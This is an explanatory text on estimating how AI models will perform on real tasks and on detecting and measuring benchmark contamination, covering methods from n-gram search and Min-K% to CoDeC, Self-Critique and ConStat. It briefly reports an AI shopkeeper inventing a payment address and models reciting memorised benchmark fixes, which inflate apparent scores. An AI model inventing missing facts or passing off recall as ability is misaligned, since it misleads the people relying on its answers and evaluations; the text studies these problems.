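1. Divide the work into parts that need different checks. The insurer needs to extract the amounts from an invoice, calculate the payment under the policy, and decide whether a claim looks suspicious.

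2. For each part, write down what would prove an answer wrong, and how soon. A program can recalculate a payment immediately. A suspicious claim may take investigators months to resolve, and nobody ever learns the truth about many of the claims the company pays. Expect the model to be stronger at the calculation.

3. Consider whether a developer could have given the model practice. Invoices and standard policies are common on the web, but the insurer's fraud records are private. Lower the estimate for any part that depends on private records, unusual software or unwritten local rules.

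4. Find the nearest benchmark and list the differences. It may provide clean text where the insurer has crooked photographs, or it may guarantee that each question has an answer where real claims often lack a document. A model that has had little practice with missing information may invent it, as the AI shopkeeper did with its payment address.

5. Estimate how long each part takes a skilled person, and compare this with the model's time horizon at the success rate the work requires. Published horizons come mostly from software tasks, so they are likely to be too optimistic for work that depends on judgement.

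6. Use a broad index of benchmarks to decide which models to try first. Don't use it to decide whether any of them is good enough.

7. Write down a predicted success rate for each part, then multiply the rates to get a rough figure for the whole job. If the insurer expects 98% for reading invoices, 95% for calculating payments and 60% for spotting suspicious claims, and errors are independent, the model will handle about 56% of claims correctly from start to finish. If a person takes over the decision about suspicious claims, the model will get its remaining two parts right about 93% of the time.

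## Testing whether a model has already seen the questions

Even the benchmark most similar to a task poorly predicts how well a model will do that task if the benchmark's questions were in the model's training data. Outsiders can rarely search that data because most developers keep it secret. Some tests instead use the probability the model assigns to each token, and others need only the model's answers.

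Any of these tests can flag a question the model never saw (a false alarm) or pass one it did see (a miss). Researchers often rate a test by its AUC (area under the curve), the chance that it gives a randomly chosen seen text a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen unseen one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

### Searching the training data

In the simplest search, a developer takes every run of, say, 13 consecutive words in a test question and flags the question if any run appears in the training text. This assumes that leaked copies are nearly exact. A 30-word question contains 18 such runs, and changing only its 13th and 26th words alters all of them. That is why the filters tried on the Olmo 3 data removed so few of the near-duplicates.

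Overlap searches raise false alarms when a test and the training data share source material. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, give the example of SQuAD, a reading test whose passages come from Wikipedia. Most training sets include Wikipedia, so an overlap search will find the passages even if the questions and answers never leaked. They also mention that a software bug can make a developer's filter fail.

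Similarity search, which found those near-duplicates, compares embeddings, so it can catch rewordings. It will miss a version whose story has changed so much that its embedding is far from the original's. It can also produce false matches, because a small change in wording can create a different problem. For example, five people can sit in a row in 120 ways but around a round table in only 24.

Benchmark authors can make the search easier with a canary string, a long random marker that they put in every test file. Before training, a developer can search the data for the marker and drop any file that contains it. OpenAI recommends that developers filter strictly by canary strings and that benchmark authors protect their files with passwords. But someone who copies a question into a forum post usually leaves out the marker, so the filter misses the post.

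Outsiders can also use a canary string to test a model. If the model can supply the string's last 16 hexadecimal digits from the first 16, it must have trained on a page that contained the string, because the chance of guessing them is about 1 in 18 billion billion. That page may not have contained any test questions, though, since people also quote canary strings when they discuss them.

### Min-K%: looking for surprising words

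Pretraining raises the probability a model assigns to the text in its training data, so a model should assign a higher probability to a text it has seen than to one it hasn't. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read these probabilities, but many commercial services do not provide them for text the user supplies.

The difficulty is that a model also finds plain, ordinary text unsurprising. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, therefore look only at the least probable tokens. An unseen text is likely to contain a few words that the model did not expect, such as an unusual name, whereas a model that has seen the text should expect even those. Their score is:

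Min-K%(x) = (1/E) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The sum covers only the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, and E is the number of those tokens. A k of 20 worked best in their trials. With that setting, the score for a ten-token text is the average log probability of its two least probable tokens. If those two have probabilities of 0.01 and 0.04, the score is −3.91. If they have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.3, the score is −1.41, which makes it more likely that the model has seen the text. The tester has to choose the cut-off above which a score counts as a sign of that.

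Shi and colleagues tried the method on 394 old Wikipedia articles about events, which the models had probably seen, and 394 about events that happened after the models' training. The average AUC was 0.72, compared with 0.67 for a score that uses every token. The method worked better on larger models and longer texts, but many benchmark questions are short.

An AUC of 0.72 is too low to tell whether a model has seen a particular question. Suppose that a model has seen 100 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions, that the scores of seen and unseen questions follow bell curves of equal width, and that the tester sets the cut-off to flag 5% of unseen questions. The test will flag about 21 of the 100 seen questions and 45 of the 900 unseen ones, so more than two-thirds of the flagged questions will be ones the model has not seen.

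Even 0.72 may be too high, because the old and new Wikipedia articles differ in subject and style as well as in whether the model has seen them. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) concludes that Min-K% and similar methods were distinguishing time periods rather than detecting training data. *SoK* (2024), a review of such tests, found the same flaw in six datasets used to validate them. A simple classifier could detect differences in vocabulary between the "seen" and "unseen" texts without using a language model. *Gap-K%* (2026), which proposes a successor to Min-K%, still uses the Wikipedia articles as one of its two benchmarks. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) points out that Min-K% itself also causes false alarms, because it tends to flag unseen text made up of common words.

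*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) gives two reasons for the weak results. Models see most pretraining text only once, among a vast amount of other text, so each passage has little effect on the model. Seen and unseen texts also share many phrases, which makes them harder to tell apart. Stronger tests require the tester to train additional models for comparison. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) found that these tests can succeed on pretrained models, but few outsiders could afford to run them.

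A remedy that takes fewer resources is to test many texts together. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, found that the weak signals become useful when combined over many documents. This suits benchmarks well, because a buyer wants to know whether the model saw the test and seldom cares about any single question.

### The ordering test

Oren and colleagues designed a test for whether a model has trained on a benchmark as a whole, with a false alarm rate that the tester can set in advance. The questions in most benchmarks have no natural order, but the published file lists them in a particular one. A model that trained on the file may have learned which question follows which, and so may assign the published order a higher probability than other orders, which a model that never saw the file should not systematically do.

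The tester joins the questions into one long text in their published order and adds up the log probabilities that the model gives to its tokens. The tester then shuffles the questions and repeats the measurement m times. If b of the shuffled versions are more probable than the published one, then:

p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)

If the published order is more probable than all of 99 shuffles, b is 0 and p is 0.01. A model that had never seen the file would produce this result one time in 100, because the published order would be equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100.

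This version can never give a p below 1/(m + 1), so very strong evidence would require an enormous number of shuffles. It also needs the published order to beat nearly every shuffle. Oren and colleagues therefore split the file into consecutive blocks, often 50 of them, shuffle the questions only within each block, and calculate for each block:

sᵢ = log p(published order) − average log p(shuffled orders)

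A standard statistical test, the t-test, then shows whether the average difference is further above zero than chance would explain. A slight preference for the published order in most of the blocks is enough to produce a positive result.

To find out what the test could detect, the researchers trained a model with 1.4 billion weights on text containing ten test sets. Seven of the sets appeared at least ten times, and the block version of the test gave a p-value of no more than 2 in 100 billion for each. The other three appeared once, and the test detected none of them, with p-values between 0.16 and 0.48. In further trials, detection became reliable at about four copies. Larger models memorise more, so the test might work on them with fewer copies.

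The test assumes that the published order is arbitrary. If a file runs from easy to hard, or numbers its questions, any competent model will assign the published order a higher probability. Oren and colleagues found this problem in MMLU, which consists of many separate files. They excluded 14 files because the test flagged models that could not have seen them. The test also fails to detect training on reworded questions, questions copied individually, or reordered files.

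The researchers applied the test to four open models and eight benchmarks. The clearest result was a p-value of 0.001 for Mistral-7B on a set of easy science questions. They advise caution about this result because, with about 30 combinations of model and benchmark, there was a 3% chance that at least one clean combination would produce a p-value that low.

### CoDeC: showing the model other questions from the test

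*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test called CoDeC (Contamination Detection via Context), which does not depend on the order of the questions. It relies on the fact that examples usually help a language model. Seeing one question from an unfamiliar benchmark helps the model predict the style and layout of the next. If the model trained on the benchmark, it has already learned the style, and the extra question may interfere with what it has memorised.

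1. Measure the average log probability that the model gives to the tokens of one benchmark item.
2. Put one or more other items from the same benchmark in front of it and measure again.
3. Subtract the first figure from the second to get Δ(x).
4. Repeat for every item and calculate the share for which Δ(x) is negative:

S = (number of items with Δ(x) < 0) / N

If the added context lowers the model's confidence on 430 of 500 items, the score is 86%. About 100 items are enough for a stable estimate.

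Zawalski and colleagues tested CoDeC on 13 models with known training data. It distinguished datasets the models had trained on from newer ones with an AUC of 99.9%, compared with 78.5% for Min-K%. The seen and unseen datasets again differed in age and type, so this comparison has some of the weakness of the Wikipedia test. In a more convincing second experiment, they fine-tuned four models on particular datasets, including some the models had not seen, and CoDeC's scores for those datasets rose above 90%.

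They suggest treating a score above 80% as a warning that the model may have seen the questions. Most unseen datasets score below 20%, but some reach 60%, often because their items have too little in common for one to help with the next. A tester should therefore run several models on the same benchmark and look for one whose score stands out.

A high CoDeC score doesn't prove that the test questions leaked. Models that the researchers trained on part of MMLU also got high CoDeC scores on MMLU questions they had never seen, and models trained on reworded or partial questions got high scores on the originals. CoDeC detects a model's close familiarity with a type of question, whether that came from the test itself or from imitations. It can therefore find benchmark-targeted training that an overlap search would miss, but a developer accused of training on the test because of a high score may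 be innocent.

Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, used CoDeC to audit the benchmarks for their own experiments:

| Model | MATH | GSM8K | GSM8K with redefined arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B (older, for reference) | 14.9% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.9% | 28.2% | 0.0% |
| Falcon3-3B | 70.8% | 78.1% | 0.0% |

They conclude that models can solve much of MATH by recall. CoDeC can't establish that, since none of these scores passes the 80% mark and the method does not measure how a model finds its answers. The last column also shows that CoDeC can miss text a model has already seen. The redefined version keeps the original GSM8K word problems and changes only what plus, minus, times and divide mean. Falcon3-3B must be as familiar with those problems as before, yet its score fell from 78.1% to zero. Presumably each problem's new definitions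 made the next problem's definitions much easier to predict, which hid the effect of the model's familiarity with the problems themselves.

### Asking the model to finish the question

A tester who has only a chat window can still give the model the beginning of a test question and ask for the rest. Wu, Zhang and colleagues did this with several mathematics tests in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025). One question in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest of the question, about when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, word for word and then gave the correct answer, 7. Llama3.1-8B made up a different question about divisors.

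The table shows how often two models reproduced the rest of a question exactly after seeing its first 60%.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The last two tests came out after the models, so they act as a control. If Qwen had been good at guessing how mathematics problems end, it would have completed some of the problems in those tests too. It also correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 questions after reading only the first 60% of each, compared with 2.0% of the LiveMathBench questions.

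The method raises more false alarms when the tester shows more of the question. With 80% visible, Llama completed three of the 30 AIME 2025 questions, which it can't have seen. AIME questions often end with a stock phrase such as "Find m + n", so a correct ending may show only that the model has learned the contest's usual wording. Missed cases are harder to count. A model may have learned from a question without being able to recite it, and an assistant trained to be helpful may point out that the question is incomplete instead of completing it.

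### Why random rewards seemed to work

These findings bear on experiments in which rewards unrelated to the right answer raised a model's score. Several research groups had reported this for Qwen models on mathematics tests, and Wu and colleagues reproduced it with effectively random rewards. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved noticeably on MATH-500, while Llama gained little or got worse.

One explanation was that Qwen is so good at mathematics that almost any training brings its ability out, and the other was that it had memorised the test. To find out which was right, Wu and colleagues used random numbers to generate arithmetic problems of up to 20 steps, which no model could have seen. On these problems, correct rewards improved Qwen steadily, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and reversed rewards ruined its performance.

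They also explain how random rewards could help a model recall an answer. GRPO limits how far each update can move the probability of a token, for instance to within 20% of its old value. A token with a probability of 50% can then move only between 40% and 60%. For a token at 85%, the upper limit would be 102%, so the limit doesn't stop its probability from rising. Random rewards therefore tend to make likely tokens still more likely, including the tokens of any answer the model has memorised.

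The Qwen base models did much worse when the researchers put questions in the official chat format, so much of the apparent improvement from training simply brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B back to what it could do without that format.

The completed questions are strong evidence that MATH-500 leaked, but the link between that leak and the random-reward results is less certain than Wu and colleagues believe. Long decimal arithmetic differs from competition mathematics in many ways besides being new, and the researchers had to give partial credit for near misses because exact answers were so rare. New competition problems would have made a closer comparison. Still, if a training method reportedly improves a Qwen2.5 model on MATH-500, it is worth checking for the same result on another model and a newer test.

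### Naming the file and reciting the patch

A tester can check whether a model has already seen a coding benchmark by asking for something the model should have to look up. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) gave models the text of a SWE-bench Verified issue and asked which file contained the bug, without showing them the code or a list of files. The best models named the right file up to 76% of the time.

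A model could do this because it knows the project, even if it has never seen the test. Programmers who have worked with Django, a popular framework for building websites, could guess where it checks passwords too. The task is also easier than it sounds, since more than 80% of the Verified tasks require changes to only one file, according to *RepoMirage* (2026).

*What File-Level Hits Hide in Bug Localization* (2026) tested how well a model finds the faulty file in SWE-bench Lite. The model found it for 62.3% of issues with the original file paths and for 42.0% after the researchers disguised the paths. Some of the 20-point difference may come from memory, but a name like "validators" also indicates what a file does. Finding the right file is therefore weak evidence that a model has already seen the issue, unless the same model does much worse on new issues from the same projects.

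A model that recites the fix gives stronger evidence that it has seen the answer before. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django had added such a parameter in about version 4.1. The model could have learned this from Django's public release notes, so the example shows outside knowledge of the answer but not necessarily training on the benchmark.

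OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 was given the task's description, tests and gold patch, and had up to 15 turns per task to adjust its approach based on the replies. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new, specific information the reply contained. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed the answer, and staff reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

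All three models reproduced specific details of the tasks or their fixes. Gemini, given only the ID number of a Django task, recited details of the description and the fix, including line numbers. GPT-5.2, given part of one sentence about missing usernames, reproduced the new check in the gold patch, including a condition about passwords that the sentence did not mention. Claude quoted a comment and four lines of code that a fix to Astropy, an astronomy program, had removed. The Claude example is weaker than the other two because the lines had been in Astropy's public code before the fix and GPT-5's question had described what they did.

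OpenAI published examples but no count of affected tasks, so its report can't show how widespread the problem was. The same procedure found fewer and milder cases in SWE-Bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete gold patch for its tasks from memory.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), human experts revealed each SWE-bench Verified issue to a model piece by piece and checked whether its responses included details they had not yet shown it. Each model they evaluated gave some evidence of recall on more than 65% of tasks, but that includes naming the right file or function, which general knowledge of the project can explain. Each model also recalled part of the actual patch or its tests on more than 18% of tasks, which is stronger evidence of recall.

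Some testers instead compare the patches that a model writes during an ordinary test with the original fixes, but this can mislead. *DDBench* (2026), a benchmark of faults in distributed systems (programs that run across many machines), found 53 successful patches that closely resembled the human ones. Of these, 47 came from six faults that leave little choice about how to repair them, much as every competent programmer would fix a missing "not" in the same way.

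### How reinforcement learning weakens the evidence

Most of these methods date from a time when models learned mainly by imitating text. Pretraining and fine-tuning make the training text more probable to the model, and Min-K% is designed to detect this. RLVR instead rewards the model's own attempts, so training on a test question this way doesn't necessarily make the question or any published solution more probable.

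Reinforcement learning can also weaken the traces left by earlier training on benchmark questions. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, fine-tuned a model on half of the questions from six benchmarks, with worked answers, and tested whether ten detection methods could distinguish that half from the other. They repeated the test after reinforcement learning on unrelated questions. The AUC of Min-K% fell from 0.75 to 0.61, and that of a stronger method, which compares the model with a second one trained on similar data, fell from 0.89 to 0.80. After longer reinforcement learning, the simple probability methods performed close to chance.

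Wang and colleagues report that having seen the questions still inflated the contaminated model's score by 7.1 points, but they compare it with a clean model that had no reinforcement learning. The contaminated model scored 5 points higher than a clean model that had received reinforcement learning.

They attribute most of the effect to the limit on updates described in the explanation of random rewards. Before reinforcement learning, the model is more confident in its answers to questions it has seen. Training raises its confidence on both seen and unseen questions, but the limit makes it rise more on the unseen ones, so the gap narrows. In experiments without the limit, the gap hardly changed. Many developers use reinforcement learning with such a limit for ordinary reasons, so a narrower gap doesn't show that a developer meant to hide that the model had seen the questions.

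The detectors did even worse on models that could already reason well before training on the test questions. After such models had trained on questions with full working, most methods scored close to chance, and the strongest reached an AUC of only 0.52 to 0.66, depending on the model. The models had learned how to answer that kind of question, so they also became more confident on the half of each benchmark they had not trained on. That left little difference between the two halves for a detector to find. Wang and colleagues recommend that developers release versions of their models from earlier stages of training, where traces of the test questions are easier to detect.

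### What Self-Critique recovers

A model rewarded repeatedly during reinforcement learning for solving one problem tends to settle on a single way of solving it. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test based on this tendency, called Self-Critique. The model is given a problem to solve, then shown its own solution and prompted for a different one. If the second solution closely follows the first, the model may have been trained on that problem.

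The method compares the attempts by the model's uncertainty at each token, called entropy, and not by their wording:

Hₜ = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

The sum runs over every token v that could come next. If two tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 0.69. If one has a probability of 99% and the other 1%, it is 0.06. Each attempt yields a list of these values, E₁ and E₂, and the score is:

Score = cos(E₁, E₂) × (length of the shorter list / length of the longer list)

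Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two lists are proportional, and the shorter list is padded with zeros. The method needs the probabilities of the tokens the model generates. It works almost as well when a service reveals only the three most likely tokens at each step.

Tao and colleagues added half of the questions from two AIME contests, along with some artificial logic puzzles, to the reinforcement learning data of two models. They then tried to distinguish the questions they had added from those they had left out. The table shows the average AUC.

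| Method | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Min-K% | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Recall, the best earlier method | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Self-Critique | 0.70 | 0.64 |

Self-Critique recovers part of the signal, but at an AUC of 0.70 it still misranks three in ten pairs of seen and unseen questions. The AIME results are also imprecise, because each contest has only 30 questions, which gives an AUC of 0.72 a standard error of about 0.09. The method will also produce false alarms on problems with only one sensible solution, because a model that hasn't seen them will repeat itself too.

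### What a negative or positive result means

All of these tests are easier to interpret with a control. Oren and colleagues ran theirs on a model trained only on biomedical papers, and Wu and colleagues included mathematics benchmarks that were too new to have leaked. If a test gives a positive result for a model that can't have seen the questions, something other than exposure caused the result.

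A negative result is weak evidence that a model is clean, because the tests miss many contaminated models. Suppose a tester thinks a model is equally likely to have trained on a benchmark or not, and uses a test that catches 30% of contaminated models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. A positive result raises the probability of contamination from 50% to 86%, but a negative result lowers it only to 42%. Running several tests helps less than it seems to, because tests that rely on the same trace tend to miss the same cases. For example, the ordering test and an overlap search will both miss reworded questions.

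A positive result doesn't show how much the leak raised the score, because a leak adds little if the model could have solved most of the leaked questions anyway. In the study by Chen and colleagues, models showed some recall on more than 65% of tasks, but disguising the code lowered their scores by only 6 to 14 points. Oren and colleagues cite earlier work in which seeing a test once during pretraining barely changed the score. To measure the effect, a tester has to compare the score with one from a fresh test.

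## Measuring how far a score falls on new questions

The most direct way to measure inflation is to give the model questions it can't have seen and check how far its score falls. But scores can fall for other reasons too. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, divided the fall into three parts, which in simplified form are:

fall in score = inflation + difference in difficulty + chance

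The tester sees only the total drop. If a score falls from 90% to 82%, the new questions may be harder, or the model may have been unlucky with them. To make a useful comparison, the tester therefore has to estimate how much difficulty and luck each contributed, and how to do that depends on where the new questions come from.

### Twin, altered and dated tests

A twin test consists of new questions that people write using the same method as the old test. It suits benchmarks with documented methods and questions that are easy to write, such as school arithmetic. Because every question is new, a twin exposes score inflation from any cause, including choosing a model version that happened to do well on the old test. Its weakness is that two groups of writers rarely produce equally hard questions. Its questions also start to leak into training data once someone publishes them.

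An altered test keeps the old questions but changes their numbers, wording or answer options. This suits subjects such as medicine, where expert question writers are expensive. It also needs fewer questions than a comparison of two unrelated sets, because each question is compared with its own altered version. For example, a model might answer 450 of 500 original questions correctly and 410 of the altered ones, with 50 answers changing from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right. Its score falls by 8 points, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 11. The same scores on two unrelated sets of 500 questions would give a wider interval of about 4 to 12.

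Each way of altering a question detects a different kind of memorisation. Rewording a question stops a model from relying on the exact text, and changing the numbers makes a memorised answer wrong. Replacing the correct option with "none of the above" stops a model from recognising it, but also changes the task. A doctor who can pick the best of four treatments may hesitate to reject all four, so some of the fall in score would occur without any memorisation. Altered tests can also miss inflation because, as *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) points out, an altered problem still requires the same line of reasoning, which a model may have learned from the original.

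A dated test uses questions published after the model's training data was collected. It works well where new questions appear regularly, as in mathematics contests and software projects. The tester doesn't have to write the questions but can't control their difficulty, and this year's contest may be harder than last year's. The tester also needs to know when training ended. Developers often state a cutoff date for pretraining, but later stages of training may include newer material.

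### ImageNet: lower scores in the same order

Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two image classification benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, the second of which contains tiny pictures in ten categories. Researchers had been tuning models on both benchmarks for almost ten years, so overfitting seemed likely. The team drew new pictures from the original sources and repeated the original labelling procedures as closely as it could. The new tests had 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10.

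Accuracy on new test images fell by 11 to 14 points for ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points for CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. The new test was large enough that chance could explain only about one point of that drop.

If tuning had caused the fall, later models should have fallen further, because their developers had been able to learn from years of earlier results on the same test. In fact, the better models, which were mostly newer, fell slightly less. A straight line described the ImageNet results well:

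new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

According to this line, a model that scored 80% on the old test would score 68.6% on the new one, a fall of 11.4 points. A model that scored 60% would fall by 13.6 points, to 46.4%. The models ranked in almost the same order on both tests.

Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they built a test from the easiest of their candidate images, accuracy returned almost exactly to its original level. Anyone who treated the whole fall as inflation would have mistaken a small difference in how people selected images for overfitting by a decade of research.

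### GSM1k: a twin for school arithmetic

For language models, the best-known twin is GSM1k, which Scale AI built to match GSM8K, the benchmark of school math problems. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*) showed each writer three GSM8K problems and asked for a new one with a given number of steps. The writers used no language models. A second person then solved each problem without seeing the answer, and the team discarded any problem where the two answers differed. Further checks, and a final selection to match the size of the answers in GSM8K, reduced 2,108 problems to 1,205.

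The team checked the match in difficulty in three ways:

- People who saw four GSM8K problems and one new problem identified the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%.
- In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 problems from GSM8K and 4.4 from GSM1k, so the new test may have been slightly easier.
- GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predates GSM8K, did about equally well on both. This is the most direct check for inflation, but models that old solve few such problems, so they could hardly have revealed a difference.

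Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Scores dropped for almost every size and version of Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models. The most advanced models of the time showed little or no drop, and some of Anthropic's Claude models did slightly better on GSM1k. Scores tended to drop more for models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's questions, which suggests that memorisation was one cause, but this link accounted for only about a third of the variation.

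Even the models with inflated scores could do arithmetic. Phi-2's score fell by 6 points, but it still solved more than half of the new problems. Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family with no sign of a drop. Zhang and colleagues doubt that Mistral kept test questions out of only that model's training data. They think a strong enough model learns to solve such problems whether or not it has seen the test, so having seen it raises the model's score very little.

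### Estimating inflation from two scores

Suppose a model scores 90% on 500 old questions and 82% on 500 new ones. The fall is 8 points, and its standard error is:

√(0.90 × 0.10 / 500 + 0.82 × 0.18 / 500) ≈ 0.022

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, so the true fall is probably between 4 and 12 points. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the fall.

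To estimate the difference in difficulty, the tester needs control models that can't have seen the old test, such as models trained before it was published. If their scores fall by 5 points on the new test, that test is harder, and only about 3 points of the original fall suggest inflation.

Those 3 points are very uncertain. Even if the 5-point difference in difficulty were exact, the interval for the remainder would run from about −1 to 7 points, so there might be no inflation. Each test would need about 1,000 questions before an estimate of 3 points could be distinguished from zero, and even then a true inflation of 3 points would go undetected about half the time.

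Subtracting 5 points also assumes that harder questions lower every model's score by the same number of points. If the control models fell from 60% to 55%, their odds of success fell from 1.5 to about 1.22, a drop of 19%. The same proportional drop would lower the tested model's odds from 9 to 7.3, and its score only from 90% to 88%. That would leave 6 points of apparent inflation instead of 3. The safest controls are therefore about as strong as the model being tested, but strong models are usually recent, and the old test may have been in their training data too.

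### ConStat: letting other models set the conversion

Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, avoid having to assume how difficulty affects different models. They define contamination by its effect on scores instead of by what is in the training data, so what they call contamination is close to inflation. Their method works as follows:

1. Choose a varied group of reference models. They used 20, plus an imaginary model that guesses at random.
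2. Run every reference model on both the old test and the new one.
3. Fit a smooth curve, H, that converts a score on the new test into the score a typical model of that rank gets on the old one.
4. Run the model under suspicion on both tests and calculate:

   δ = old score − H(new score)

5. Repeat the calculation many times with random resamples of the reference models and questions, which shows how uncertain δ is.

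In their illustration, a model scores 72% on the old test and 60% on the new one. The curve shows that models scoring 60% on the new test typically score only 37% on the old one, so the estimated inflation is 35 points. Subtracting the model's two scores gives only 12 points because the new test is much easier.

ConStat can use three kinds of new test, and a fall on each means something different. If a model does worse on reworded versions of the old questions, it has probably memorised their text. If it handles those but does worse on new questions of the same type, its gains are limited to the questions it practised. If its score falls only on a different benchmark of the same skill, the cause may be harmless. Phi-2, for example, scored 39 points higher on GSM8K than its MathQA result predicted. The researchers suspect that much of this gap arose because GSM8K lets a model write out its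 working, while the MathQA test required it to choose an option immediately.

ConStat tested its method on 61 models deliberately trained on benchmark questions. The method detected 98% of the models that should have done worse on new questions of the same type, and its estimates of score inflation closely matched the true amounts. Among public models, it estimated inflation of about 8 points for Mistral-7B on GSM8K and for Llama 3 70B on ARC, a science test. None of the reference models did significantly worse on reworded questions, so testing with rewording alone would have found nothing.

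ConStat measures inflation relative to the reference models. If every reference model has gained 5 points from leaked questions, the curve treats those 5 points as normal. The method can therefore show that one model's score is more inflated than its rivals' scores, which is often what a buyer needs to know, but not that a whole field is free of inflation.

### What dated tests have found

Mathematics contests provide new problems every year, along with human contestants' scores. Balunovic and colleagues used those scores to adjust for differences in difficulty between years. For example, if the top tenth of contestants scored 60% in 2024 and 50% in 2025, a model that scored 50% on the 2025 contest should have scored about 60% on the 2024 one.

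Many models did better than this on the 2024 AIME, often by 10 to 20 points. QwQ-32B-Preview exceeded its expected score by about 40 points. With only 30 problems a year, chance could produce a 10-point gap for a single model, but it is very unlikely to produce a 40-point gap. The gaps were much smaller on HMMT, a less famous contest with the same number of problems, which suggests that models had seen more of the AIME problems or had practised more on similar ones.

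New contests can contain problems similar to ones already online. Balunovic and colleagues found 8 such problems among the 30 on the 2025 AIME, compared with 1 among the 30 on HMMT. Most were easy, so they probably had little effect on the results.

Models soon became too good for these contests. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes how MathArena, the platform that ran the contest tests, switched to questions based on new research papers. Its ArXivMath test gets a new edition almost every month, and the team retires each edition after three months. A language model drafts questions from the papers, and a person checks them. One edition costs about $100 in computation and takes a day of human review. Of the 57 questions in the August 2026 edition, 25 came from papers that settled an open problem, so even experts did not know the answers until shortly before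 the test.

Models take the test without internet access, because they could otherwise look up the papers. The table shows the results for three editions.

| Model | August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.5% | 91.5% | 90.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.0% | 82.1% | 79.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 82.5% | 87.7% | 83.0% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.9% | 64.2% | 45.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 43.9% | 45.3% | 38.3% |

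The score of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model on the platform, fell by 19 points between August and October. The other four models' scores fell by an average of about 4 points, so the October questions may have been slightly harder. That would leave about 15 points of Kimi's fall unexplained. But each edition has only about 50 questions, and the 95% interval for Kimi's fall is nearly 19 points either way. A buyer would need results from more editions before concluding that anything was wrong with the August score.

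Dekoninck and colleagues report that a model's scores on editions published before and after its release are almost always very consistent. Inflation on MathArena therefore seems small, as expected with such new questions. Across all MathArena's current tests, Kimi trails GPT-6.1 Sol by 26 points, which puts it four to six months behind the leading models. This gap is a difference in ability on new mathematics, and it doesn't show that open-weight models' scores on older benchmarks are more inflated.

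Another MathArena test, BrokenArXiv, gives models false statements to prove. A model that always said it couldn't find a proof would score 66.7%, and no open-weight model scored higher than that. GPT-6.1 Sol scored between 80% and 86%. An open-weight model that does reasonably well on questions with true answers may still be bad at judging whether a claim is true.

Dated coding tests work the same way. LiveCodeBench, which Ganhotra cites as a remedy for ageing benchmarks, groups programming problems by publication date. A tester can plot a model's score month by month and look for a sudden drop after its training cutoff. If the scores of models with different cutoffs drop at different dates, harder problems can't be the explanation, because a harder month would lower every model's score at once.

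*SWE-rebench* (2025) applies the idea to software repairs. An automated process keeps collecting new tasks from GitHub. The benchmark's team runs every model in the same simple harness with the same instructions, so differences in harness don't affect the comparison. But a model may score below its developer's published figure because the developer used a better harness. The gap between the two figures therefore doesn't measure inflation.

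### Public and private tests

Benchmark authors can also keep their questions private, as with FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems written by experts. Across 28 models, scores on ArXivMath and on FrontierMath's hardest tier had a correlation of 0.95, so a public test with fresh questions ranked models much as a private one did. The correlation doesn't rule out inflation shared by all the models, because adding 10 points to every score on one test wouldn't change it.

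Private tests also have drawbacks. Outsiders can't check the questions, and Balunovic and colleagues note that the owners may give only some companies access. The problem is worse when the owner also develops the model being tested. Ganhotra cites OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5, which reported a score of 73.1% on an internal coding benchmark, up from 68.5% for the previous model. The announcement included no results for competitors and did not describe how the company had built or checked the test.

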